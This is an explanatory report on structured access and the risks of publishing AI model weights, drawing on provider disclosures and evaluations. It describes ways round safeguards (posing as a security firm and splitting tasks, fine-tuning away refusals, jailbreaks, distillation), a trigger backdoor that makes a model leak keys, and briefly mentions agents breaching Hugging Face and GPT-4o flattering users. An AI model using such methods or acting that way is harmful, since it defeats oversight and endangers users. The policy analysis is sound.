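These controls treat all users alike until someone's behavior reveals a harmful purpose. A provider can instead decide in advance who may use which abilities. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) gave this approach its name. The developer lets people use an AI system without giving them a copy, which keeps dangerous abilities from spreading while still allowing safe uses. The developer must limit what people can do with the system and stop them from removing those limits by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Shevlane argued that cloud services do both better than software running on users' own hardware, but had only early examples to cite at the time.

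Anthropic took the idea much further on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic thought the model was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare. It gave a group of companies and other organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the first partners.

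Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June. Anthropic was then adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, but it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would need such abilities. It also expected many other companies to have equally strong models within six to twelve months. Restricted access gives defenders a head start, and the value of that head start depends on how many of them can use it before it ends.

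With the next generation, Anthropic offered the same underlying model with two levels of safeguards, as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 went on general sale with the classifiers described above. Glasswing partners received Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, and a small number of biologists were to get a version that kept those safeguards but lacked the biological and chemical ones. The arrangement continues with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Much of the protection now lies outside the weights, so anyone who obtained Fable's weights without the classifiers would have something close to Mythos.

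OpenAI faced the same problem with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) explains that Astra was the first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. A model at this level may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The version for ordinary customers could review code for security, but Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that it would not create exploits. OpenAI first gave the full abilities to a small group that included the US government and companies already in its trusted access programme. It declined to name those companies to Fortune (2026).

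OpenAI planned to widen this access through Daybreak, its security programme, which has had two tiers since August. Daybreak Blue is the starting point for most defenders, and Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks on systems and research into new flaws. The company told Fortune that more users would get Astra's cyber abilities through Blue once it was confident in the model's behaviour. By late November, Blue customers still got the standard safeguards on Astra unless their organisation also had approval for Red. On the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, even customers with that approval got the standard safeguards unless Red was switched on for the request.

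Google restricted Gemini 4 Argon for a much shorter time. It announced the model on 30 September and gave it first to cybersecurity experts in the Fairwind Program, which *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) had introduced four weeks earlier. *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* (BOL News) reports that Google wanted to use these testers' feedback to strengthen the safeguards before a wider release, for which it had not set a date. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October. Testers could find obvious faults in the safeguards in those thirteen days, but defenders had hardly enough time to repair much software.

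In November 2026 the main programmes worked as follows.

| Programme | Who can apply | What approval changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Security teams | Advanced cyber abilities on Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and others |
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Life scientists | Advanced abilities for biological research |
| OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Fewer refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but usually not on Astra |
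| OpenAI's Daybreak Red | Businesses and other organisations | Fewer refusals on Astra and GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval |
| Google's Fairwind Program | Governments and vetted organisations | Google's most advanced cyber abilities, for internal security teams |

Vetting gives a provider information that no filter can get from a request. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on an organisation's security history and ethical record, and requires the organisation to track which employees use the model. OpenAI asks applicants what work they intend to do, and after approval an administrator must still switch Daybreak on for particular people or projects. Both companies forbid customers to resell their access. But the provider still relies on each customer's security and honesty. A blog post, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026),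 says that members of a Discord group reached Mythos Preview that spring with the help of a contractor's access. The post is a weak source, but failures of this kind are to be expected when hundreds of organisations have access to a restricted model.

### What monitoring has found

Two especially serious findings that providers have published from their records both come from Anthropic. The first concerns GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a hacking group it believes the Chinese state sponsored. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. It spent about ten days working out the extent of the operation, closing accounts as it found them, and published a report in November. The hackers had targeted about thirty organisations and broken into a small number. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets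 and made a handful of decisions during the operation.

The hackers got Claude to help by claiming to work for a security company and giving it small tasks that each looked legitimate. The filters and trained refusals therefore failed, and the later review caught the operation only after some of the intrusions had succeeded. Several security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as server addresses, that others could use to check its account. By September 2026, Anthropic had reported that state services, criminals and lone individuals had all adopted this method, and that anyone could download software that reproduces much of it.

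The second finding, in the September 2026 report, concerns biology. Anthropic described five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that Anthropic could discover this partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees. In one case, the proposed research had links to a military research institute, according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*. The cases differ a good deal in how well the controls worked:

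- A researcher whose group was working on pathogens with an enhanced potential to cause pandemics used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weaker models, because the classifiers on the stronger ones block such work. Anthropic judged that Claude had mainly given clerical help with data analysis and study design.
- A customer of the reseller mentioned above had Opus 5 write a complete grant application in about an hour. It proposed experiments on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifiers let this through because the stated aim was to make a virus less dangerous, although the same knowledge could help someone make one worse.
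- Two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely for medical purposes, and met little resistance. Anthropic had designed its biological classifiers to keep novices from making known weapons, not to stop experts from studying new compounds.

In the toxin cases, Anthropic closed the accounts in May 2026 for evading its regional restrictions and told the public in September. One of the researchers had been using Claude to write quarterly progress reports, so the work had probably gone on for months. In the grant application case, any later review would have come after the user had the finished text.

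Anthropic concludes from the cases that state institutions routinely get round its access controls, and that providers can safely offer the strongest biological abilities only to vetted users. It does not present the cases as proof of an imminent attack. Its conclusions may well be right, but outsiders have little evidence to check them against. Anthropic names neither the researchers nor their institutions, so nobody else can assess how dangerous the research was or how much Claude contributed. The company also has an interest in showing that the danger is real and that its controls can deal with it. The hacking cases in the same report are easier to check, because Anthropic prints internet addresses and file names for some of them, and Microsoft had already described one Russian group's method of attacking hotel guests through the WiFi.

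### Ways round the controls

Jailbreaks remain possible on every hosted model, including those with the strictest filters. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, which lets a user work with the model as though it had no safeguards. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for one, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short first test. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that, as far as it knew, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough for the general release of a model at this level. A week later it released Fable 5 and called the safeguards robust enough.

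Anthropic considers it probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak. It wants to make the remaining ones so slow and expensive to find that it notices them before they are widely used. Its filters therefore depend on monitoring. This aim is realistic for a hosted model because the provider can fix a gap for all users once it finds it.

Fine-tuning services can also weaken a hosted model's refusals, by training it on a customer's examples. Casper and colleagues note that several of the experiments on removing safeguards used such services rather than downloaded weights. In 2023, researchers used OpenAI's own service to undo most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. The provider can screen the examples, test the resulting model, keep its filters in place, and delete the model if something goes wrong. Later experiments have got past the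 screening with harmful training sets in which each example looked innocent on its own. Providers can avoid the problem by not offering fine-tuning for their strongest models, but customers who need it then have to go without.

A thief who copies the weights escapes all of these controls permanently. The thief could be an outside hacker, an employee, or someone at a company that hosts the model under contract. In 2024 the research institute RAND listed 38 distinct ways to attack a developer for its weights, from bribery to exploiting hardware flaws. Earlier that year, a customer's employee leaked a model that the French company Mistral had shared for early testing. A developer can make theft slower and easier to detect by limiting the flow of data out of its servers and watching for unusually long transfers. At ten megabytes per second, copying a file as large as Kimi K3's, which is 1.56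 terabytes, would take about 43 hours. Anthropic uses such limits under security rules it adopted in May 2025, but it did not promise that those rules would protect against the most capable state attackers.

Outsiders can also recover some weights through the API itself. In 2024, researchers spent under 20 dollars to reconstruct the final layer of two small OpenAI models from the models' answers. That layer was a tiny part of each model, and OpenAI changed its API to make the attack harder.

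Distillation does not need the weights, only a large number of the model's answers. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. Based on its own records, Anthropic said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and exchanged more than 16 million messages with the model. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which is no more than a busy programmer might need.

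Anthropic's September report describes further campaigns by seven laboratories in China, and calls one by Alibaba the largest. The laboratories mostly got access through resellers, who opened accounts with false names and stolen cards. They especially wanted Claude's written reasoning, which Anthropic tries to conceal and which is more useful for training than the answer alone. One laboratory tested more than 12,000 requests to see which would reveal the reasoning, then built a larger campaign on the few that worked. Anthropic also alleges that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot AI sent Claude conversations from their own users, some containing names and company data, and trained on its replies.

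A provider can make distillation slower and more expensive, but a rival can still train a model on the answers the provider sells. That model does not inherit the safeguards around the original, and the rival can publish its weights. In its own experiments, Anthropic found that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even if the collected answers hardly touch on those subjects. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public cannot use. Outsiders cannot tell how much of Kimi K3's ability came from Claude, because Moonshot AI does not publish its training data.

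## The safety argument for withholding weights

A hosted provider's controls leak, but a developer that publishes weights gives up all of them for good. The safety argument for withholding weights builds on that loss. It has five premises:

1. Some models can materially help a person cause severe harm.
2. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards trained into them and switch off the filters around the model.
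3. Nobody can watch how people use downloaded copies.
4. Nobody can recall or correct those copies.
5. Hosting the same models would prevent much of the harm.

Therefore developers should not publish the weights of such models.

The conclusion applies only to models dangerous enough to satisfy premise 1. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that open-weight models without dangerous abilities are a public good, and that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open weights. He agrees that developers can do little to guard or monitor published weights and cannot withdraw them. But he wants mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and hosted, to determine whether openness adds to the risk. Anthropic sells hosted models, and some critics had accused it of trying to protect its business.

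Even some strong supporters of open weights accept that providers lose some control over safeguards when they release the weights. Microsoft and NVIDIA signed an open letter in favour of open-weight models that summer, as Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* notes. But in a joint paper quoted in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), the two companies concede that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights. The main disagreement is over how much a dangerous model helps an attacker and how much harm API-only release would prevent.

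### Help with severe harm

The evidence is strongest for hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 and stalled at around step 11. The security firm Irregular ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers for *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* and saw it write custom exploits and change its approach when the first attempt failed.

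The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested how far models could get in turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 reached 21% of the possible milestones, compared with 38% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview. A model can therefore do much of a skilled attacker's work, though GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, was well behind the best hosted models.

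Researchers also run uplift trials, which compare people who have a model with people who do not on tasks related to weapons or hacking. Zhang describes a trial in which the group with a model was about four times more accurate than the control group. That is a large effect, but someone who does well on a test would still need to take several more steps to produce a working weapon.

Some open-weight developers act as though premise 1 is true. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Z.ai judged GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Moonshot AI has said it aims not to publish weights that would extend the frontier of hacking ability, and The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*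 reports that it removed hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The best objection is that tests measure what a model can produce, while severe harm requires much more. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report found substantial uncertainty about the real-world risk from weapons because making them involves practical barriers. An Astral Codex Ten essay points out that the median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist incidents by non-state groups is zero. The essay argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and that governments will clamp down after the first small success.

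The essay makes a serious point about biology but concedes its main weakness, that attempts are so rare that none might happen between the small improvement and the enormous one. Open weights add a further difficulty. After a first attack, a government could order a provider to switch off a hosted model, but it could not reach copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded, and could only try to stop the next release.

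The objection is weaker for hacking, because an attacker needs no laboratory or rare materials. Even so, AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and do not penalise a model for setting off alarms. A model that gets a third of the way through one of them would probably do worse against a well-run company's network.

### Safeguards that users can remove

Removing a model's refusals is easy. Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, tested more than 130 models with hundreds of requests that a terrorist might make and scored how consistently each refused. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, scored 97 out of 100. A copy altered to remove its refusals scored about 3. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that free tools can remove refusals from smaller models within minutes, and that the model library Hugging Face had more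 than 29,000 repositories advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards. Most people who want such a model therefore only need to know how to download one.

The filters around a model are even easier to remove. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but Casper and colleagues call it trivial for a user to disable, since the user decides which programs to run. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that fine-tuning on common, harmless data can erode a model's refusals. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.ai itself.

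Some open-weight models are released with weak safeguards. In 2026, SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, evaluated GLM-5.2 alongside Claude Opus 4.7. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on hacking and biology tasks. It refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology, which can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it, so the comparison of the two models' hacking ability is less certain.

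SaferAI ran GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's own API, where Z.ai could have added filters, as Anthropic does. The result therefore shows how little Z.ai chose to block, but does not measure what happens after someone alters the weights.

CAISI did use downloaded weights, unaltered, and got a more mixed result. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when CAISI added a publicly known jailbreak. It refused none of ten exploit-development tasks that stated no such purpose. The wording of the request seems to matter a lot, which would also help explain SaferAI's result. CAISI regards its figures as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model, because anyone who runs it on their own servers can remove the refusals altogether.

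Openness alone does not make a model's refusals worse. In Tech Against Terrorism's tests, unaltered open-weight models scored about as well as hosted ones, and altered models were the only type that failed every time. A more important objection is that removing refusals only exposes abilities the model already has, so an attacker gains little if the model never learned anything dangerous. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that even a version of gpt-oss that the company deliberately trained for harmful tasks fell short of its hosted model o3. This objection applies to weaker models and models trained on filtered data, but not to a model that can already write exploits.

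### Copies that nobody can watch

Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer knows very little about what they do with them. Casper and colleagues report over three million downloads a month for gpt-oss-120b, but this figure does not show how many people run the model or what they use it for, and one download can serve a whole company. Tse and colleagues add that developers can no longer detect patterns of abuse or trace an incident back to a user. They also cannot ensure that the output carries a watermark or other label identifying it as AI-generated, since users can remove these.

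If the researchers whose work on pathogens worried Anthropic had run Kimi K3 on their institute's servers instead of using Claude, Moonshot AI would have had no records of the work and no account to close.

The evidence on misuse is lopsided. Anthropic could document most of the detailed cases in its reports because it could read the conversations, and nobody has comparable records for open-weight models. Tech Against Terrorism found one extremist chatbot but no other evidence that terrorists or extremist groups used the models it tested. That is mildly reassuring, though we would expect to see few cases even if such use were common.

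Ordinary use of open-weight models can still be monitored. Willison found nine companies offering GLM-5.2 through OpenRouter, each of which can inspect the requests it serves. An employer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor its staff. Tse and colleagues also concede that providers of hosted models see little of what customers eventually do with the output. Many people choose downloaded weights because no provider sees their data, and hospitals and law firms have good reasons to do so. But an attacker can also choose to run a model where no one else sees the requests, which is all the safety argument assumes about monitoring.

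### Copies that nobody can recall

OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version without users having to do anything. Four months later OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which it could not have withdrawn in the same way. It could have taken down the official download page and issued a corrected version, but people would have kept using and sharing the old copies. Casper and colleagues draw this contrast to show what options a developer has, without claiming that gpt-oss-120b had a fault like GPT-4o's.

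A correction to an open-weight model works only if the people who built on the earlier version adopt it. Tse and colleagues warn that one unrepaired flaw in an open model may cause failures in all the products that share it. Other people can also introduce flaws. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to train a hidden trigger into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. When the altered model ran inside a programming tool and encountered the trigger, it leaked the project's passwords and keys. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to check a cryptographic signature, which shows whether a file is the one the developer published. This protects users who check, but Alibaba cannot remove bad copies from other people's machines.

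Developers have a reason to wait because they can publish a hosted model's weights later but cannot take published weights back. If a developer is unsure how dangerous a model is, hosting it for a few months gives outsiders less access but lets the developer still choose either kind of release. Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 follows this reasoning, though two weeks is very little time to discover how people might misuse a model.

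Permanence is also one of the main attractions of open weights. AISI lists among their benefits a base that providers cannot change or withdraw. A company that builds a product on such a model knows the model will behave the same way next year. The danger from an old copy may also shrink with time. Once software companies have fixed the flaws a model can find, that model is less useful for breaking into their products. This is much less true of biology, where knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous stays useful regardless of software updates.

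### Altered image models

The clearest documented harm from open weights comes from image generators. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models are now the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They cite work by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such images. People took published models, trained them to produce illegal images, and shared the results. The original developers could not see this happening or withdraw the models.

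The case shows that premises 2 to 4 hold in practice and on a large scale. At least where demand is high, it also counters the claim that hardly anyone would bother to alter a model for harmful purposes.

The abuse of image models is weaker evidence of how much severe harm language models would cause. An image generator can run on a good home computer, while the strongest open-weight language models cannot. More importantly, the image is itself the illegal product, so the harm does not depend on any further skill. Someone who asks a language model for help with a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and considerable practical skill. Casper and colleagues mention language models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks and thousands more with their safeguards disabled, but they describe no harm from these that is as well established as the abuse of image models.

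### Who can run the largest models?

A common objection to the argument is that few attackers could run a frontier open-weight model. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion weights, which take up about 750 gigabytes in the one-byte format that CAISI used. An Nvidia H200, a chip made for data centres, holds 141 gigabytes, so an attacker would need at least six just to store the weights, and more for the calculations. Kimi K3's file is about twice as large. Fine-tuning models of this size requires skilled people and still more hardware. Tse and colleagues accept the point and conclude that the risk from the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced groups.

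Their own framework also contains the reply that only one group has to do the difficult part, which is altering the model. Once that group publishes the result, everyone else can download a version without safeguards. This reply is strong for small models such as Llama 3.1 8B, which many people can run at home. It is incomplete for a model the size of GLM-5.2, because each downloader still needs the hardware to run it.

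The group could solve that problem by hosting the altered model and selling access to it. Customers would then need only an internet connection and a way to pay. Such a service would be more exposed than a downloaded file, because the police could look for its servers and customers, and its operators could see what customers ask. But shutting it down would not destroy the weights, and another group could open a new service with the same file.

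An attacker does not have to own the hardware. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on cloud servers, and criminals can rent servers too, with stolen cards if necessary. AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated attack with GLM-5.2 cost about $46 at Z.ai's advertised API prices. A private server would cost more to keep running, but the estimate gives an idea of how little computation a single attempt requires. Attackers may not even need an altered copy of the model. GLM-5.2 did not refuse CAISI's exploit tasks, so an attacker could try similar requests through an ordinary host and hope the host is not monitoring them.

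The hardware requirement keeps many amateurs from running the largest models in private. It is a modest obstacle for an organised criminal group and hardly one for a state. It will probably also weaken as developers make smaller models more capable.

### Misuse of hosted models

The other major objection, to premise 5, is that people misuse hosted models as well. The most detailed cases on record involve hosted models. The GTG-1002 hackers, for example, got Claude to do most of their work. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 and found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, according to The Next Web. If attackers can get what they want from a hosted model, a developer that withholds its weights deprives honest users of them and gains little safety.

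But these cases are a poor basis for comparing the two forms of release. We know about misuse of hosted models because providers keep records. Nobody knows how often people use open-weight models for the same purposes, so we can't compare the rates of misuse.

The cases also show that a provider can respond after a safeguard fails. Anthropic closed the GTG-1002 accounts, and xAI and Google can block a jailbreak once they know about it. An attacker using a hosted model therefore has to keep finding new accounts or jailbreaks and avoiding detection, while one running an altered copy on a private server does not.

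Putting a model behind an API achieves little if the provider does not use the controls that an API makes possible. GLM-5.2 refused nothing in SaferAI's tests, even though Z.ai was hosting it. It is reasonable to claim that hosting would prevent much of the harm if the provider screens requests, keeps records and acts on them, but not every company with an API does so.

The benefit of withholding weights also depends on the attacker. Hosting a model with strong safeguards will stop most people who act on impulse or have little skill, since they give up after a few refusals or expose themselves by trying again. It makes misuse harder for organised criminals but often fails to stop them. A capable state may steal the weights or train its own model, and Amodei thinks the most dangerous model may be one that a government trains in secret and never releases. The argument for withholding weights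 is therefore strongest where a model would let unskilled people or small groups do something they could not do before. Whether a release would do this depends on its marginal risk, which is what it adds to the models and information they already have.

### Loss of control

A separate worry from deliberate misuse is that an AI system might pursue its own aims against the wishes of the people responsible for it, and that they might be unable to stop it. Researchers call this "loss of control", and they use "alignment" to mean the work of giving a system the intended aims.

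Astral Codex Ten argues against open weights on the grounds that nobody can permanently align a model that anyone may download and retrain, whether the danger is a malicious user or the model itself. A developer that found a reliable way to give a powerful model safe aims could apply the method to every copy it hosted. If the weights were published, however, a single careless or reckless user could retrain a copy and remove those aims, and the developer could not repair that copy or even find out that it existed.

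Tse and colleagues, by contrast, cover misuse and accidents in their framework but leave out how openness affects loss of control, because they see "no substantial evidence" that publishing weights makes this risk worse than keeping them private. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. Z.ai publishes weights and so has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it still seems a fair description of the evidence. No one has documented a loss of control caused by public weights. Keeping weights private has not prevented serious incidents either. In July 2026, as The Next Web recounts, Hugging Face had to defend itself against a breach by OpenAI's agents, which ran on models whose weights OpenAI had not published.

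However, we would not expect to have evidence yet, because the concern is about systems more capable than today's. A developer that waits for clear evidence before taking the risk into account might not get that evidence until after it has published the weights of a dangerous model.

Astral Codex Ten does not support restrictions at present, for two reasons. First, nobody yet knows how to align AI reliably, so the large companies have no solution that hobbyists could undermine. Second, if the companies did find one, their hosted models would still be about six months ahead of the best open-weight models. That would give them time to warn people and prepare, and their stronger, aligned models could then help contain a dangerous weaker one. The blog adds that someone who downloads weights can use a model but cannot improve on it as a frontier laboratory would, because training a better one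 takes enormous computing power.

The argument depends on the hosted models being aligned, their owners using them for defence, and the lead lasting. The author expects the lead to stay at around six months, but AISI's hacking tests found a gap of four to seven months in 2026, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. Even if the lead lasts, containing a harmful system may be harder than building one. If the hosted models are not aligned, their lead makes matters worse, because the most capable uncontrolled systems would belong to the companies that kept their weights private.

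Loss of control adds less to the case for withholding weights than misuse does, at least for current models. Publishing weights will become a more serious problem if someone finds a dependable alignment method, because anyone with a copy could then remove a protection that worked.

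## How much risk a release adds to what is already available

Someone who wants to break into a company's network can already use search engines, free hacking tools, older open-weight models and any help they can get from a hosted model. A newly published model makes the attack more dangerous only if it gives them something more, and this added danger is the marginal risk of the release. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the extent to which open-weight models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or older technology such as web search. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus in favour of judging openness this way, and its definition allows for releases that lower a risk as well as those that raise it.

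### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues adapt their method from computer security, where analysts spell out who might attack and how before they judge a defence. It has six steps, which they try out on the automated search for flaws in software:

1. Identify the threat. The attackers here are lone hackers, small groups and states, who would use a model to find flaws they can exploit.
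2. Describe the existing risk without open-weight models. Attackers have long had tools for this, such as fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until it fails.
3. Describe the existing defences. Companies run the same tools on their own products, pay outsiders who report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw is not enough.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which attackers had succeeded with an open-weight model. They also doubted that a provider could police such use of a hosted model, since looking for flaws is ordinary work for security staff.
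5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. Models can help them too, for instance by extending what a fuzzer covers, and defenders have better access to their own systems.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumes that defenders keep better access to the best tools, spend money on using them, and do not see the balance shift dramatically as models improve.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low, but the same steps led them to the opposite conclusion for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, but a fine-tuned open-weight model lets someone with no skill produce images of a particular person, and many such models run on a laptop or a phone. The harm was well documented by then, and the only promising defence was to target the images and the models tuned to make them.

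The conclusion about hacking was reasonable in February 2024 but is now out of date. GLM-5.2 wrote custom exploits when Irregular tested it, so step 4 would need a new answer, and the assumptions in step 6 look much less secure. The method lets later readers see which part of the argument has to change.

Kapoor and colleagues also used the steps to examine seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons. They judged six of them incomplete, and four gave no evidence on whether open-weight models added to the risk. In a typical case, researchers showed that a model could give accurate information about pandemic pathogens but did not check whether the same information was on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed. A lack of evidence for added risk also does not show that the risk is small.

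Zhang finds a related gap in later work, which often does not specify what kind of attacker a test is meant to represent. An explanation that greatly improves a novice's chances may be useless to an expert who already knows it. Zhang therefore wants evaluators to define six attributes of the attacker before testing, including technical skill, knowledge of the field, money and time.

### A worked example

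The comparison can be written as a formula:

added harm = attempts × (chance of success with the model − chance without it) × harm per success

In an example with invented numbers, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to extort money from companies by locking their computers. They succeed 1% of the time without the model and 3% of the time with its full help, and each success does $1 million in damage. If the developer publishes the weights, every attacker can get full help, and the added harm is 1,000 × 0.02 × $1 million, or $20 million a year. If the developer hosts the model, its safeguards stop some attackers from getting help, and those attackers still succeed 1% of the time.

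| Share of attempts the safeguards stop | Added harm if hosted | Added harm if published | Extra harm from publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $20 million | $20 million | $0 |
| 50% | $10 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| 90% | $2 million | $20 million | $18 million |
| 99% | $0.2 million | $20 million | $19.8 million |

GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking tasks on Z.ai's own API, so access through that API was close to the first row. Claude Fable 5 is presumably further down because of Anthropic's filters, but nobody outside the company can say how far.

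Now suppose another company has already published an equally capable model. Attackers have a 3% chance whatever the developer does, so publishing adds no expected harm. The hosted model's safeguards prevent no harm either, because anyone they stop can switch to the open model. If the existing open model is weaker and gives attackers a 2% chance, publishing the new one adds $10 million in expected harm. If it gives them a 2.8% chance, publishing adds $2 million. The added harm approaches zero as the best available open model gets closer in capability to the new one.

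The formula keeps the number of attempts fixed, which may be wrong. If easy help drew in another 500 attackers, the published model would lead to 45 successes a year instead of 10, and the added harm would be $35 million. The formula is harder to use for biological weapons, because attempts are so rare, and the possible harm so great, that the result depends almost entirely on guesses. It is still useful for finding which numbers two people disagree about.

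### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate how much it could help an attacker. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. Earlier developers had mostly reported how often the released version of a model refused harmful requests, which reveals little about what the model could do after someone modified it.

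They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it refused almost none. For biology, they then trained it to search the web while answering sets of biology questions and finding errors that OpenAI's o3 had inserted into laboratory protocols. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, which require breaking into a system or cracking a code to retrieve hidden text.

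The researchers compared the result with the hosted model o3 and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives human scores for several of the tests.

| Test | Human score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors in published laboratory protocols | 42% for the median expert | All models scored lower |
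| Correcting errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | All models scored lower |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile | All models scored higher, but below the experts' joint answer (80%) |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | None | The tuned model scored 3 points below o3 |
| Attacks on five simulated networks | None | No model completed any of them unaided |

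On biology, the tuned model did worse than o3 on all of OpenAI's own tests except the one on practical know-how, where the two were practically level. The tuned model was one point ahead in the research paper, but o3 came first in the model card, which used a slightly different version of gpt-oss. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests, on which the tuned model scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

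The training barely improved the model's hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Web searches seldom helped either. The model mostly failed for reasons not specific to hacking, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but doing so on a live system would risk discovery.

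OpenAI concluded that even the tuned model did not reach "High", the level in its safety framework at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It expected the release to add only slightly to the biological ability that open-weight models already offered.

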